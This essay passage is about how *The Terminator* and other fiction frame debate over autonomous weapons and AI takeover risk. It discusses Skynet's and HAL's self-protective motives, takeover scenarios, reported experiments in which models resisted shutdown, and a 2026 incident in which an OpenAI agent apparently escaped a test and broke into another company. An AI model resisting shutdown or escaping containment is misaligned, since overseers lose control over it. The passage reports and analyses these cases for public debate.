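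In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Carpenter, who was there, heard no campaigner mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate. Defenders of the weapons brought up science fiction to dismiss the campaign against them as hype. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

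For her 2016 article, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. She drew on "constitutive" theories of culture, in which stories do more than push people towards a conclusion and also provide the shared ideas they use to argue. That fits what happened in Geneva, where fiction was common ground for campaigners, journalists and opponents. A campaigner and a general can disagree about autonomous weapons and still understand the same joke about *RoboCop*. There is much less evidence that fiction gave the campaigners their views.

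In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) gave another reason to doubt that films caused the concern. American films and television series show armed robots in many ways, not only in uprisings. If fiction were driving the politics, it would be hard to explain why the uprising became the dominant image. She suspected that people chose it because they were already uneasy about machines that decide whom to kill. Reynolds (2023) gave fiction a larger role, listing the campaign among the cases where fiction directly influenced politics because fiction gave campaigners stories to tell.

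Interviews are weak evidence of where people's opinions come from. Campaigners might not know how much a film affected them when they were young, and they had good reason to play it down when their opponents were calling them hysterical. They also used films when it suited them. Carpenter cites a piece titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published on its website in February 2014. Wareham also said the campaign's first press release had made clear that "we're not talking about the Terminator".

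### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI takeover discourage comparisons with *The Terminator*. In 2021, a podcast host asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. She answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said no sensible person expected computers to spontaneously want to hurt people.

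skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both of them and replies that Skynet has no such wish and attacks only to protect itself, which is an instrumental reason. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on its crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. In skluug's view, the argument for taking AI risk seriously needs only two claims, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* illustrates both.

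skluug accepts that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet isn't very clever, since people can fight it on fairly even terms. But a more capable machine would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", which is an odd reason to tell people not to think of the film.

Writers who try to avoid comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* can mislead readers. A Vox article with a headline saying that AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator* summarised Paul Christiano's scenario as one in which AI systems gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence of every kind, including control of the military, and that this half of his scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the headline or the other way round.

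The way Skynet gets its power is also more realistic than its robots. In *Terminator 2*, the government removes human decisions from strategic defence, and a country with armed rivals has an obvious reason to want faster decisions than people can make. In *AI 2027*, fear of a rival also keeps a suspect system in use. To Pontiki's *AI* (2026), a Greek newspaper article about AI researchers' warnings, concludes that the most frightening thing about Skynet was that people gave it the power to act.

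Skluug is right about the script, but a comparison to *The Terminator* conveys whatever the listener remembers of it, and many people remember a war against metal skeletons. A listener who is told only that AI risk is like the film may learn nothing about gradual disempowerment. Saying only that the two are nothing alike may lead the listener to conclude that machines would have no reason to resist being switched off. A speaker can avoid both mistakes by adding that Skynet's motive is plausible but its long war is not.

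skluug also makes an argument from honesty. Many experts reject the comparison, skluug suspects, mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. If they then go on to describe machines killing everyone, the audience will wonder whether it has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

### Arguing from fictional evidence

An older objection would apply even to a film that got everything right. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that a story is never an attempt at forecasting, because a storyteller has to choose each detail instead of giving probabilities, as a forecaster can. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a sword "forged of pure titanium with 30% probability" and may turn out to be somebody else.

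Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If each detail independently has an even chance of being right, a story with ten details has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right in full. Yudkowsky expresses this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats the future in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit claim, meaning one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Narrowing these down to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and choosing between the four would take only two more. The figures are illustrative, but they show why he objects when people begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. They have skipped the step that requires nearly all of the evidence, which is deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

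Yudkowsky also thinks that people who would never call a film a prophecy still treat its events as something that once happened. They respond to a proposal to build a very clever AI with "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" He once did this himself during an argument about brain implants. Somebody mentioned an unimpressive character with implants in a novel by Vernor Vinge, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a person who didn't exist.

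The rule that fiction isn't evidence applies to both sides of the argument. *The Terminator* is not evidence that AI systems will attack people, or that people would win if they did. The rule also counts against skluug's closing claim that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so, since people also write about vampires, which don't exist. Similarly, the tale of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can illustrate their argument but can't add to the evidence for it.

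### Are the warnings themselves fiction?

Some critics think that the people who warn about takeover have themselves mistaken fiction for fact. In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2024) traces the AI industry's claims about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) to fiction that people have taken literally. "Orga" and "Mecha" are the words for living beings and machines in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

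Heffernan's main example is the director Stanley Kubrick. While making *2001*, he consulted computer scientists and adopted their vision of intelligent, evolving machines. The film then influenced AI research, so scientists were partly following a story that other scientists had inspired. When Kubrick returned to the subject in the 1980s, progress in AI had stalled and he was worried about the environment. This time he planned a dark fairy tale about a company that keeps trying to turn machines into living beings during a climate crisis.

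Heffernan thinks that people in the AI industry fear autonomous machines as an unconscious defence, because they cannot face their responsibility for the damage the industry does to society and the environment. On this view, treating AI as an agent with its own plans then distracts everyone from the companies that build it and the resources they consume.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that a literary thought experiment now serves as a "quasi-political forecast", and that the people promoting it most loudly are building the systems they warn about. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its basic concepts are vague and partly out of opportunism.

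Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers described AI in human terms, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Bareis and colleagues also describe the effect on policy. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. An advocacy group behind that warning also helped draft a Californian safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

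But an idea's origin in fiction does not refute it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and the next year thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made real ones possible. Wells got the details badly wrong, since his bombs kept exploding for days. His novel was no evidence that atomic bombs would work, but dismissing Szilard because of it would have been a serious mistake.

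The same reply applies to motives. Some people in the industry may fear machines because they feel guilty, but this is hard to test, and a critic of Heffernan could just as easily claim that she concentrates on the climate because extinction by machines is too frightening to consider. Commercial interest is a better reason for suspicion, because a company may benefit if its product seems immensely powerful. People should therefore check the company's claims, but its commercial interest doesn't show that they are false, and Turing issued a similar warning in 1951 without having a product to sell.

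The arguments should be judged by their premises. Gallow and Thorstad do this by asking whether resources help with most goals and whether training produces goals that would lead to catastrophe. If they are right, the case for expecting a takeover is weaker, regardless of any influence from films. Bareis and colleagues partly do the same when they look for unsupported assumptions, but they searched the databases in September 2024 and left out books and blogs, where they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place. Their review is good evidence of weaknesses in the papers they read, but weaker evidence about the best versions of the argument or later tests of AI agents.

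Heffernan's point about distraction doesn't depend on where the warnings came from. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against it for individuals, but not for governments with limited time. Her concern with companies is closer to some takeover scenarios than she suggests. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose control because companies and governments find it profitable to replace them, so explaining that danger requires discussing who profits.

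### "Skynet Day"

The break-in by OpenAI's agent in July 2026 quickly got a name from fiction. *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by WTOP News, presents "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026. It opens by saying that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, did warn us, and compares the agent to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open doors. But it then says that the Skynet of the *Terminator* films "is not at hand".

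Other newspapers also used the film to attract readers, and their journalists then had to explain which parts of it didn't apply. Kurir's Serbian article *"Skynet" ponovo u centru pažnje zbog AI incidenta* calls "Skynet" a simple way to describe worries about systems with too much autonomy, but insists that the incident doesn't prove AI has a will of its own. To Pontiki retells the plot of *Terminator 2* before reporting that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

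A familiar word can also lead people to connect subjects that have little to do with one another. NDTV's *The Skynet Question* covers an American surveillance programme called Skynet, a plan for thousands of cheap military drones, experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and the question of whether AI is conscious. The surveillance programme tracked suspects through their phone records and shares little except its name with a machine that resists being switched off.

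People who work on these problems differ in how much they use the films. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, called the July break-in "the first true AI safety incident" without referring to Skynet. Cameron said in 2024 that "the Skynet problem" is "an actual thing". The Associated Press also recalls that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might be able to make life-and-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. In Geneva in 2014, a picture from the same series was used to make such worries look exaggerated.

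Heffernan's criticism partly applies to the coverage of the break-in. In the Associated Press article, a "rogue" system escapes and hacks into another company "on its own". OpenAI built the system, set the test and was responsible for containing it, but a reader could finish the article thinking mainly about the machine. *Terminator 2* itself shows the human role in building the machine. Its heroes win over the engineer whose research will lead to Skynet, then go with him to his company and blow up the laboratory.
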